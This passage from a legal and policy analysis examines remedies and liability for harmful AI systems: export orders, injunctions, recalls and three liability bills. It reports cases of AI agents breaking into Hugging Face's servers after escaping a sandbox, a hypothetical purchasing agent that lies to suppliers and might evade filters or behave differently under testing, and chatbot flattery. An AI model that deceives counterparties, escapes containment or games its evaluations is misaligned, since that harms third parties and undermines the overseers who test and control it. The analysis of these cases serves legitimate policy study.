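The Federal Trade Commission's methods are slow. In a 2023 settlement, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed not to use facial recognition for surveillance for five years, but it had stopped using the system at issue in 2020. The commission can ask a court for a quicker, temporary order, but it would have had to show that the chatbot's flattery was probably an unfair or deceptive practice, and the flattering update would have been gone by the time it had gathered the evidence. European authorities now have recall powers under the AI Act, but those would be hard to use against a chatbot not classed as high-risk.

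### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

In a letter received on June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two of the most advanced AI models in the world (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The suspension covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it cut off everyone. Both models therefore went out of use without any official having found a defect in them.

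#### The legal basis

The department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to a single company that it now needs a license to export something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two provisions cited in the letter. One is an export regulation on military intelligence, which covers users from specified countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The other is part of a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

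Neither fits very well. The letter restricted every foreign national, not only those from the listed countries. A bigger problem is that using a chatbot may not count as an export. Under the regulations, giving a foreigner in the United States access to controlled technology can be an export only if it "releases" the technology. A person who types a question to Fable 5 sees the answer but not the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

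The department's best reply is that enough access to a model could transfer some of its technology through distillation, in which someone asks the model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. The Harvard essay compares this to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a finished program's source code, but the rules still don't treat giving the program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. That is a strong argument about the text of the existing rules, though distilling a chatbot may be more practical than reverse engineering software. Rozenshtein calls the government's legal authority plausible.

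A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on June 23. The department withdrew the order a week later, so the court may never decide the question.

#### The reason given

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use two Anthropic models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he gave no basis for the restrictions. Both could be right, because he seems to have named a danger without explaining why these two models posed it.

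Anthropic gave a different reason. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the company understood that officials were worried about reported ways to "jailbreak" the models, or get around their safeguards. Anthropic called these weaknesses minor and said other companies' models had them too.

#### Why it was not a finding of defect

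Although a jailbreak could be a defect, the Commerce Department did not have to show that the models' safeguards were worse than they should have been, or compare them with those of other models. The order restricted who could use the models, and it would have let Anthropic keep serving Americans if the company could have identified them. A defect such as bad brakes is dangerous regardless of the driver's nationality. Export officials could also worry about a model because it works well.

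The procedure also differed. NHTSA must hear from the manufacturer before ordering a recall, and it must publish its decision and the information behind it. Anthropic received a confidential letter that took effect immediately. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export office, told Congress that no other agency had reviewed the order and that the law didn't require such a review.

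A car recall specifies a remedy, so the company knows what it has to do. After the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) had to write to the department to ask who could decide to restore access, and when. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the department first allowed release to certain trusted partners. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access on July 1. Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* says that Anthropic had added safeguards, which makes the episode look a little like a repair. However, Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) found it unclear which changes had satisfied officials.

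Just Security suggests that without broader safety rules for AI, the department may only be able to issue private, one-off orders like this one. Such orders would be a poor substitute for a recall power, because an official worried about a model that deceives its users would have to present the problem as one of foreign access, and Americans could lawfully keep using the model.

### Florida's request for an injunction

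Florida is trying to restrain OpenAI through the courts. The Florida Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June in the circuit court for rural Highlands County. *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026) reported in mid-September that the case had spent part of the summer in federal court before a judge sent it back.

On September 28, Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction, which would apply while the lawsuit is under way. It would stop OpenAI and Altman from developing AI models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) lists the incidents that Florida cites as evidence, including the Hugging Face intrusion, attempted attacks on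 US government websites and unauthorized access to an Australian health department site. OpenAI replied that it wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". The court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

To get a temporary injunction in Florida, a plaintiff must normally show that it will probably win, that it faces harm money cannot repair, that it has no other adequate remedy and that the order would serve the public interest. Florida courts have relaxed some of these conditions when the state enforces a consumer protection statute. Florida's request about minors follows fairly directly from its lawsuit, which accuses OpenAI of misleading parents and collecting children's data.

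Florida's request about development is harder to justify. A consumer protection statute covers how a company sells and advertises, and OpenAI doesn't deceive Floridians by training a model in California. Florida could argue that OpenAI will sell the next model with the same promises, but an order against those promises would address that more directly. The court would also have to describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail, and "guardrails" could mean anything from an outside audit to a right to stop the training.

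Shortly before Florida's request, OpenAI announced that it was pausing training on its most capable models until it had better safeguards. OpenAI could argue that the pause makes a court order unnecessary. Florida could answer that OpenAI can end the pause whenever it likes. The GPT-4o rollback has the same weakness, because OpenAI could reverse it too.

A recall covers a particular product, while an injunction governs what a person or company does next. NHTSA's recall of the software that Waymo released between August 20 and November 5, 2025, for example, doesn't cover later versions. An injunction can apply to models that don't exist yet, and a defendant who disobeys it is in contempt of court and may have to pay fines. LASST's proposed order against unauthorized access to computers would work the same way.

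| System | Would a car-style recall cover it? | Would Florida's order cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| The current version of ChatGPT | Yes, if it has a safety defect | Only its supply to minors |
| A model still in training | No | Yes, unless a third party provides guardrails |
| An unreleased research model, like the one in the July intrusion | No | Probably, if OpenAI is still developing it |
| Another company's model with the same fault | Only after a separate decision | No |

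A recall also suits a regulator that employs engineers, while a judge who issues an injunction may have to supervise compliance. If OpenAI hired an auditor and Florida called the auditor too lenient, a judge in Highlands County would have to decide what counts as adequate oversight of an advanced AI model.

### What a recall cannot do for a model

Waymo's recall covered every driverless car in its fleet, but service could continue because the company could repair the cars with a software update. A shared fault is much more serious when nobody has a fix, because withdrawing the faulty version then means withdrawing the whole product, along with everything other companies have built on it. Restoring an older version helps only if that version lacks the fault. OpenAI had an earlier version of GPT-4o to restore, but this remedy would not work if every earlier model also lied to suppliers.

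A patch can also hide a fault without fixing it. Waymo's engineers could identify the rule they had got wrong, and they changed the software so that a car no longer prioritized moving out of the way over waiting for the bus. The developer of the purchasing agent has no such rule to correct. It could add a filter that blocks any email with an invented price, but the agent might then falsely tell mills that a rival had offered faster delivery, or hint that other suppliers had been "more flexible".

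A filter can still be a good remedy. Recall law is concerned with danger to people, and a filter can reduce that danger without changing the underlying agent, just as a guard makes a circular saw safer without dulling the blade. But an agent, unlike a saw, may look for a way around the safeguard. Before accepting a patch, a regulator should therefore test the agent on lies that the patch was not designed to stop, such as false delivery dates or order volumes. The regulator should also check emails from real use, in case the agent recognizes the tests and behaves differently during them.

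Users who depend on a model can make it harder to withdraw. In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5. Many users protested, including some who had come to regard the older model as a friend, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. These users valued some of the qualities that plaintiffs call defects. OpenAI did not retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT until February 2026.

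For businesses, the cost is easier to estimate. In the earlier example, the purchasing agent caused an expected loss of $500 a year for each of the 1,000 businesses using it. Suppose that doing without it costs a business $60 a day in staff time. A 19-day withdrawal, as long as Anthropic's, would cost each business $1,140, more than twice the expected annual loss. Requiring employees to approve every email that mentioned a rival offer, at $5 a day, would cost $95 over the same period. The cheaper restriction seems better here, provided the employees check that the offers are real. But this comparison doesn't account for the fact that the bakeries benefit from the agent while the mills bear the losses.

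None of these remedies works for a model whose weights the developer has published. Waymo could fix every car because it owned them all, and a carmaker can find most owners through state registration records, but nobody keeps a register of who has downloaded a model. The developer can take down its own copy, publish a warning and release a corrected version, and a hosting site such as Hugging Face can remove the files. But people who already have the weights can keep running them, copy them and train new models from them. Some may also have a reason to keep the old version. Car owners who ignore a recall gain nothing from faulty brakes, whereas a buyer may save money when the agent bluffs.

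## Bills in Congress and the states that choose a frame

Recalls and injunctions can prevent further harm, but they don't compensate people who have been hurt. Three bills would change who must compensate them, and each describes the AI system differently. The AI LEAD Act treats it as a product. The AI Agent Accountability Act treats it as a hacking danger that its operator and developer must control. Rhode Island's bill treats the system's conduct as if it were a human's. None of the three was law by early December 2026, and the federal bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless both houses pass them by then.

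### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act on September 30, 2025. Parents can sue the maker of a defective toy car, and Hawley asked why AI should be any different, according to Senator Josh Hawley's office in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025). The bill's text, the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, covers almost any software that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions. A developer would be liable if it caused harm in one of four ways:

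- It took too little care in designing the system.
- It took too little care in its instructions or warnings.
- It made an express promise about the system that the system did not live up to.
- It sold or distributed the system in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" in foreseeable use or misuse.

The first two grounds are forms of negligence. The fourth is strict liability, and it applies even if the developer "exercised all possible care".

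To prove a defective design under the first ground, a plaintiff must normally show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". The bill sets no separate test for the fourth ground, whose wording closely follows section 402A of the American Law Institute's 1965 restatement of tort law. Many courts have applied that section by asking what an ordinary consumer would expect. Plaintiffs would argue for this easier test. Developers would answer that Congress can't have meant to require an alternative design for negligence but not for strict liability. Courts might take years to settle this.

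For deceptive behavior, the most important clause may be the definition of "design", which includes "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear in the covered product". The purchasing agent's developer therefore couldn't argue that inventing rival offers fell outside the agent's design. The definition of harm also includes financial injury, which most American product law does not.

The flour mill might still get nothing, because the bill lets attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals sue but doesn't mention companies. This looks like a drafting mistake, since the heading of the liability section refers to "harm to business or consumer" and the definition of a claimant includes corporations. Under the current wording, a miller who trades in his own name could sue over the invented quote, but an incorporated mill probably couldn't.

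The bakery would mostly avoid liability. A deployer is liable as a developer only if it substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it, and using the system as the developer intended doesn't count as either. If the developer is in the case and can pay, the court must dismiss such a deployer on request. If the developer is bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the deployer can be liable in its place and may then try to recover the money from the developer. Agency law would roughly reverse this order, since it looks first to the bakery for liability.

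The bill would also bar developers from using their contracts with deployers to waive rights, rule out a court or procedure, or "unreasonably" limit liability for harm the system causes. The same ban would apply to the terms and conditions that developers and deployers give their users, and courts could not enforce terms that break it. The ban would probably stop AI companies from forcing injured users into private arbitration, but a reasonable cap on damages might survive.

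The AI LEAD Act would give victims four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. That helps people whom an AI system has deceived. The mill, for example, might not learn for years that the rival offer never existed. The act would also apply to harm that occurred before Congress passed it. It would override state law only where the two conflict, so states could keep stronger protections. Durbin did not run for reelection in 2026, so a new version will need another Democratic sponsor.

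### The AI Agent Accountability Act

On October 1, 2026, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced a second bill, according to Targeted News Service's *Senators Hawley, Murphy Announce Bipartisan AI Agent Accountability Act* (2026). Accounts conflict on whether they had introduced it. Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that they had, while LaCasse wrote a day later in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that they had announced plans to do so.

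The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which requires intentional access to a computer. The act already punishes people who recklessly cause damage, but only if they meant to break in. Leonard Bailey, who once ran a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, said he would not consider charges under the current statute for hacks by AI agents (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). The bill would extend liability to companies that never intended a break-in.

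*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, summarizes a US senator's bill on liability for AI agents. Operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would "recklessly" cause damage or loss by hacking. Developers would be liable if they knew, or should have known, that the agent could hack but failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Both would face civil and criminal liability, and the US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases.

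It is unclear whether the operator's rule requires knowing that a hack will happen or only disregarding the risk that one might. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes the rule as liability for "reckless deployment", which suggests that disregarding the risk is enough, and describes the developer's rule as liability for "reckless design". Recklessness is harder for prosecutors to prove than "should have known", which is the language of negligence.

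The difference matters because prison is possible. The existing act allows up to a year in prison for a basic first offense of obtaining information, and up to five years if the offender acted for commercial gain. 葉 reports that Murphy has said executives could go to jail. Federal law seldom imprisons people for carelessness alone, so defense lawyers would fight hard over the wording.

Under the "should have known" version, nearly every developer of an advanced model would meet the knowledge condition, since developers measure their models' hacking ability and publish the scores. Cases would then depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable, much as in an ordinary negligence case. The sponsors would also have to address the act's existing ban on suits over negligently designed software, because the rule for developers appears to allow such suits.

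The operator's rule resembles the old law on dogs, under which an owner was liable once he knew that his dog bit people. Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, makes a similar argument about the current statute. In Kajunju's view, the first company whose agents hacked somebody could say it didn't know they would do that, but no company can say so after several such incidents. This argument would be strong under a recklessness standard, but it is weak under today's law, because knowing that agents sometimes break into computers is different from knowing that they are doing so now.

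Bailey doubts that an amendment would help, because computer-crime laws are supposed to be neutral about technology. Congress could meet that objection with an amendment that covers anyone who recklessly runs software that breaks into computers, whether the software is an AI agent or a simple worm.

Reasonable safeguards are harder to define for a model whose weights anyone can download, because users can remove its restrictions. 葉 reports that the security company Mindgard got Kimi K3, an open model from China's Moonshot AI, to produce dangerous information about cyberattacks and biological weapons. If users can remove every safeguard, a court might decide that the developer should not have released the weights. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open models.

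Hawley promotes the bill in the language of product law. "At the end of the day, they're a product," he said of AI agents, according to Roll Call. That description fits the bill's duty on developers to build agents safely better than it fits the liability of operators, who can be liable for running an agent even if it has no design fault.

### Rhode Island's comparison with a human

At a Senate hearing on September 30, 2026, Georgetown University law professor Paul Ohm said that the published reports on the July intrusion would read like a criminal indictment with a confession included if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee", as Johnson reports. A bill introduced in Rhode Island in 2025 would have made a similar substitution a rule of liability.

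The Rhode Island bill would make a developer strictly liable, however careful it had been, when its model injures someone who was not using it, if a human who did the same thing would have been negligent or would have committed an intentional tort or a crime. The bill is aimed at harm that the user neither intended nor could have foreseen. Rhode Island's legislature ended its 2025 session without passing it.

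Part of the scholarly case for this test comes from a gap in vicarious liability. An employer is liable for an employee's tort only if the employee committed one, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that an AI agent can't commit a tort unless it has a legal duty to violate. The Rhode Island test avoids this problem by having the court imagine a human in the agent's place, so nobody has to decide whether software can owe duties. Victims also don't have to explain what went wrong in training, because a jury can recognize an invented quote as a lie without hearing from an engineer.

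Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favors strict liability for AI developers, argues that under negligence law, a developer that takes every known precaution has no legal reason to worry about the danger that remains. Courts in negligence cases usually ask whether a company skipped a particular precaution, and rarely ask whether it should have run the system at all.

The Institute for Law & AI essay calls the use of an imagined human "the Fictive Approach" and prefers to give AI agents real duties. It warns that comparing an AI's acts to a person's may hide important differences between them. For example, about 1,200 agents used the July message board, and some only answered other agents' questions. A court would have to decide whether to imagine 1,200 conspirators, a few hackers with helpers, or one person who did everything. That choice could change which acts were wrongful, though it would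 matter less if one developer had to pay for all of them.

This test matters most in fraud cases. A human buyer who invented a rival offer to get cheaper flour would have committed fraud, so the mill could recover from the developer without proving that anyone at the developer or the bakery meant to lie. The court would still have to infer what the imagined buyer knew, but could do so from the agent's conduct, as Gervais and Nay suggest. Neither federal bill would help an incorporated mill, since the AI LEAD Act doesn't let companies sue and the AI Agent Accountability Act concerns hacking. But the Rhode Island bill wouldn't help Michael Lines or the family of Sewell Setzer, because the people harmed were users.

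### The Hugging Face intrusion under the three bills

The table assumes that each bill had been law in July 2026 and that it applied to OpenAI.

| | AI LEAD Act | AI Agent Accountability Act | Rhode Island bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could bring a case | Attorneys general and harmed individuals | Hugging Face, federal prosecutors and state attorneys general | Hugging Face |
| What they would have to prove | A defect or carelessness in the design that caused harm | Reckless operation, or missing safeguards on an agent that OpenAI knew could hack | That a human who did the same would have committed a tort or crime |
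| Likely result | OpenAI wins | Hugging Face recovers its costs; a conviction is uncertain | Hugging Face wins |

The AI LEAD Act, like existing product law, is hard to apply to a model that was never sold or distributed. Under the bill, a company is a developer even if it builds a system only for its own use, but a defect is judged "at the time of sale or distribution". OpenAI never sold or distributed the research model behind most of the agents. The few others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol without the safeguards in the version that OpenAI sells. A plaintiff could argue that OpenAI's careless testing made the design defective, because the bill's definition of design includes "testing". OpenAI would reply that a claim of defective design still requires a sale.

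Hugging Face couldn't sue under the act anyway. A person whose own data the agents copied could sue, but would have to show that the copying injured them. The US attorney general could ask for an injunction and civil penalties, though the bill doesn't say how large the penalties would be.

The AI Agent Accountability Act fits the facts much better. OpenAI was both operator and developer, and it knew the agents could hack because it was measuring how well they did it. Hugging Face would point to the restart on July 7 and the product safeguards OpenAI had left out of the test. OpenAI would answer that the sandbox was its safeguard and that it had closed the hole it found. A civil jury would probably side with Hugging Face. The existing act already counts the cost of investigating an intrusion as a loss.

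A criminal case would be less clear-cut. Prosecutors would need proof beyond a reasonable doubt, and OpenAI's repairs between June 27 and July 7 are evidence that it took the danger seriously, even if it underestimated it. Executives would have a further defense if, as OpenAI says, the significance of the message board was not apparent to the leaders responsible. Any such prosecution would have to concern a later incident, since the Constitution bars Congress from criminalizing past conduct.

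The Rhode Island test would settle most of the dispute. People who used stolen credentials to enter another company's servers, knowing that they had permission to attack only a practice target, would have committed a crime. The agents' written reasoning is evidence of that knowledge, and nobody would need to attribute it to OpenAI's staff. The parties would first dispute whether Rhode Island law applied, since neither company is based there. If it did, they would mostly dispute how much Hugging Face lost.

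### Ohm's case for strict liability

Hawley chaired the hearing at which Ohm spoke, "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks", and the July intrusion was its main example. Hawley said Sam Altman had declined an invitation to testify. Roll Call reports that OpenAI said it had received the invitation the previous Friday.

Ohm thinks existing law can do a good deal, through state negligence and product liability claims and the Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair and deceptive practices. But Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that he expects years of "confusing case law" without a new statute. Because criminal laws traditionally depend on human intent, he asked senators to consider strict liability when an AI agent injures or kills someone or damages critical infrastructure. LaCasse reports that Ohm would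 apply strict liability for serious injury and death to deployers as well as developers. Ohm also proposed letting consumers sue both under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act when an agent commits a cyberattack.

A numerical example shows what strict liability adds to a duty of reasonable safeguards. Suppose a developer wants to run a hacking test that is worth $500,000 to it. Even with every reasonable precaution, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the agents will escape and cause a blackout that costs $2 billion. The expected loss is

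0.001 × $2 billion = $2 million.

The test's expected cost to society is four times its value. A developer liable only for missing safeguards will run it anyway, because it has taken every precaution and would owe nothing for the blackout. A strictly liable developer will cancel the test or find a safer one, provided it could pay $2 billion. A company with $100 million in assets would face an expected cost of only $100,000 and go ahead, so strict liability for disasters probably needs compulsory insurance to work.

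Ohm's limits are sensible because people near a failed power grid have no contract with the developer and no way to protect themselves. But the limits also exclude most of the harm in the July intrusion. Nobody was hurt, and a court might not put a site that hosts AI models in the same category as a power grid, even though the US government counts information technology as a critical infrastructure sector.

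Another witness, Kurt Gaudette of the security company Dragos, described an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. An AI system directed the attacker toward the utility's control network and tried thousands of passwords, but the attack failed because the utility had changed its default credentials. If it had succeeded, a human criminal would have been behind the harm. Strict liability for the developer is harder to defend when a criminal chose the target, although the developer is often the only one of the two who can be found.

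### Objections about innovation and China

Opponents say liability would slow American companies. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that the AI LEAD Act and another Hawley bill would set back American AI and the economy. Liu reports that Senator Joni Ernst, a Republican, said at the hearing, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." Gary Peters, a Democrat, also worried about slowing development. Ruben Gallego, also a Democrat, doubted that China, which restricts the internet so heavily, would let rogue agents operate unchecked in its own economy.

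Gallego's reply about agents inside China is plausible, but it barely addresses whether Chinese developers would face the same costs as American ones. Ernst objects to a pause, which none of the three bills requires. But liability raises costs, and a developer unsure what a jury will call a "reasonable safeguard" may delay safe products.

The AI LEAD Act would reduce the competitive disadvantage for American developers in their home market, because it covers foreign developers too. Before offering a system in the United States, foreign developers would have to appoint a representative there to receive lawsuits. If a Chinese developer ignored a judgment, the American business using its model could be liable instead, which would give businesses a reason to prefer developers that can pay. These provisions would not help American companies competing in other countries.

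*Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House would rather rely on lawsuits than on new rules, but that experts doubt current law covers rogue agents. That doubt is a problem for the White House's approach, because lawsuits can keep AI safe only if victims have a claim that can succeed even when no human intended the attack. The bills are attempts to provide one.

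### Other drafts and the White House accord

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act on October 7, 2026. The bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026), *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Hugging Face and the flour mill are both third parties. The same day, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate framework on catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

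Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act is modeled on agency law. He released it as a discussion draft on June 29, according to DLA Piper's *Senator Warner's discussion draft on securing AI agents* (2026), and it now has a bill number, S. 5051. Users could appoint "custodial user agents" to shop or manage accounts for them on large online platforms. A summary from Warner's office (2026) describes the agents' duties as "fiduciary-like", or close to those of a trustee or lawyer. An agent may not benefit itself at the user's expense or depart from the user's instructions. It must act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person, keep real-time records, and get the user's consent before delegating its authority. The Federal Trade Commission would keep a registry of trusted agents, according to a one-page outline from Warner's office.

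These duties would address Christina Lee's "shadow principals", since an agent could not favor a shop that pays the agent's developer if doing so cost the user money. But the duties are owed to the user, so an agent that lies to a mill to save its user money may still be serving that user faithfully. The bill also doesn't settle when an agent can legally bind its user, as Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out, so courts would still have to decide whether the bakery owed the mill for flour its agent ordered without permission.

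The White House has chosen voluntary commitments from AI companies. On September 29, the day before the hearing, it unveiled an executive order on "super intelligence" and an industry accord, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Several heads of leading AI companies signed the accord, which makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely. Roll Call reports that the accord calls for companies to adopt "layers of controls and audits", its nearest equivalent to a containment duty. LaCasse reports that it also includes a voluntary testing regime.

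President Trump called the accord "morally binding", and breaking it would not by itself make a company liable. But if a signatory told the public that it had these controls when it did not, the Federal Trade Commission or a state could treat the statement as deceptive. A plaintiff under the AI LEAD Act might also call the commitment an express warranty, which the bill defines to include any material promise "relating to a covered product". A general promise to develop technology safely is probably too vague to qualify, but a promise to audit a particular model before release might not be.
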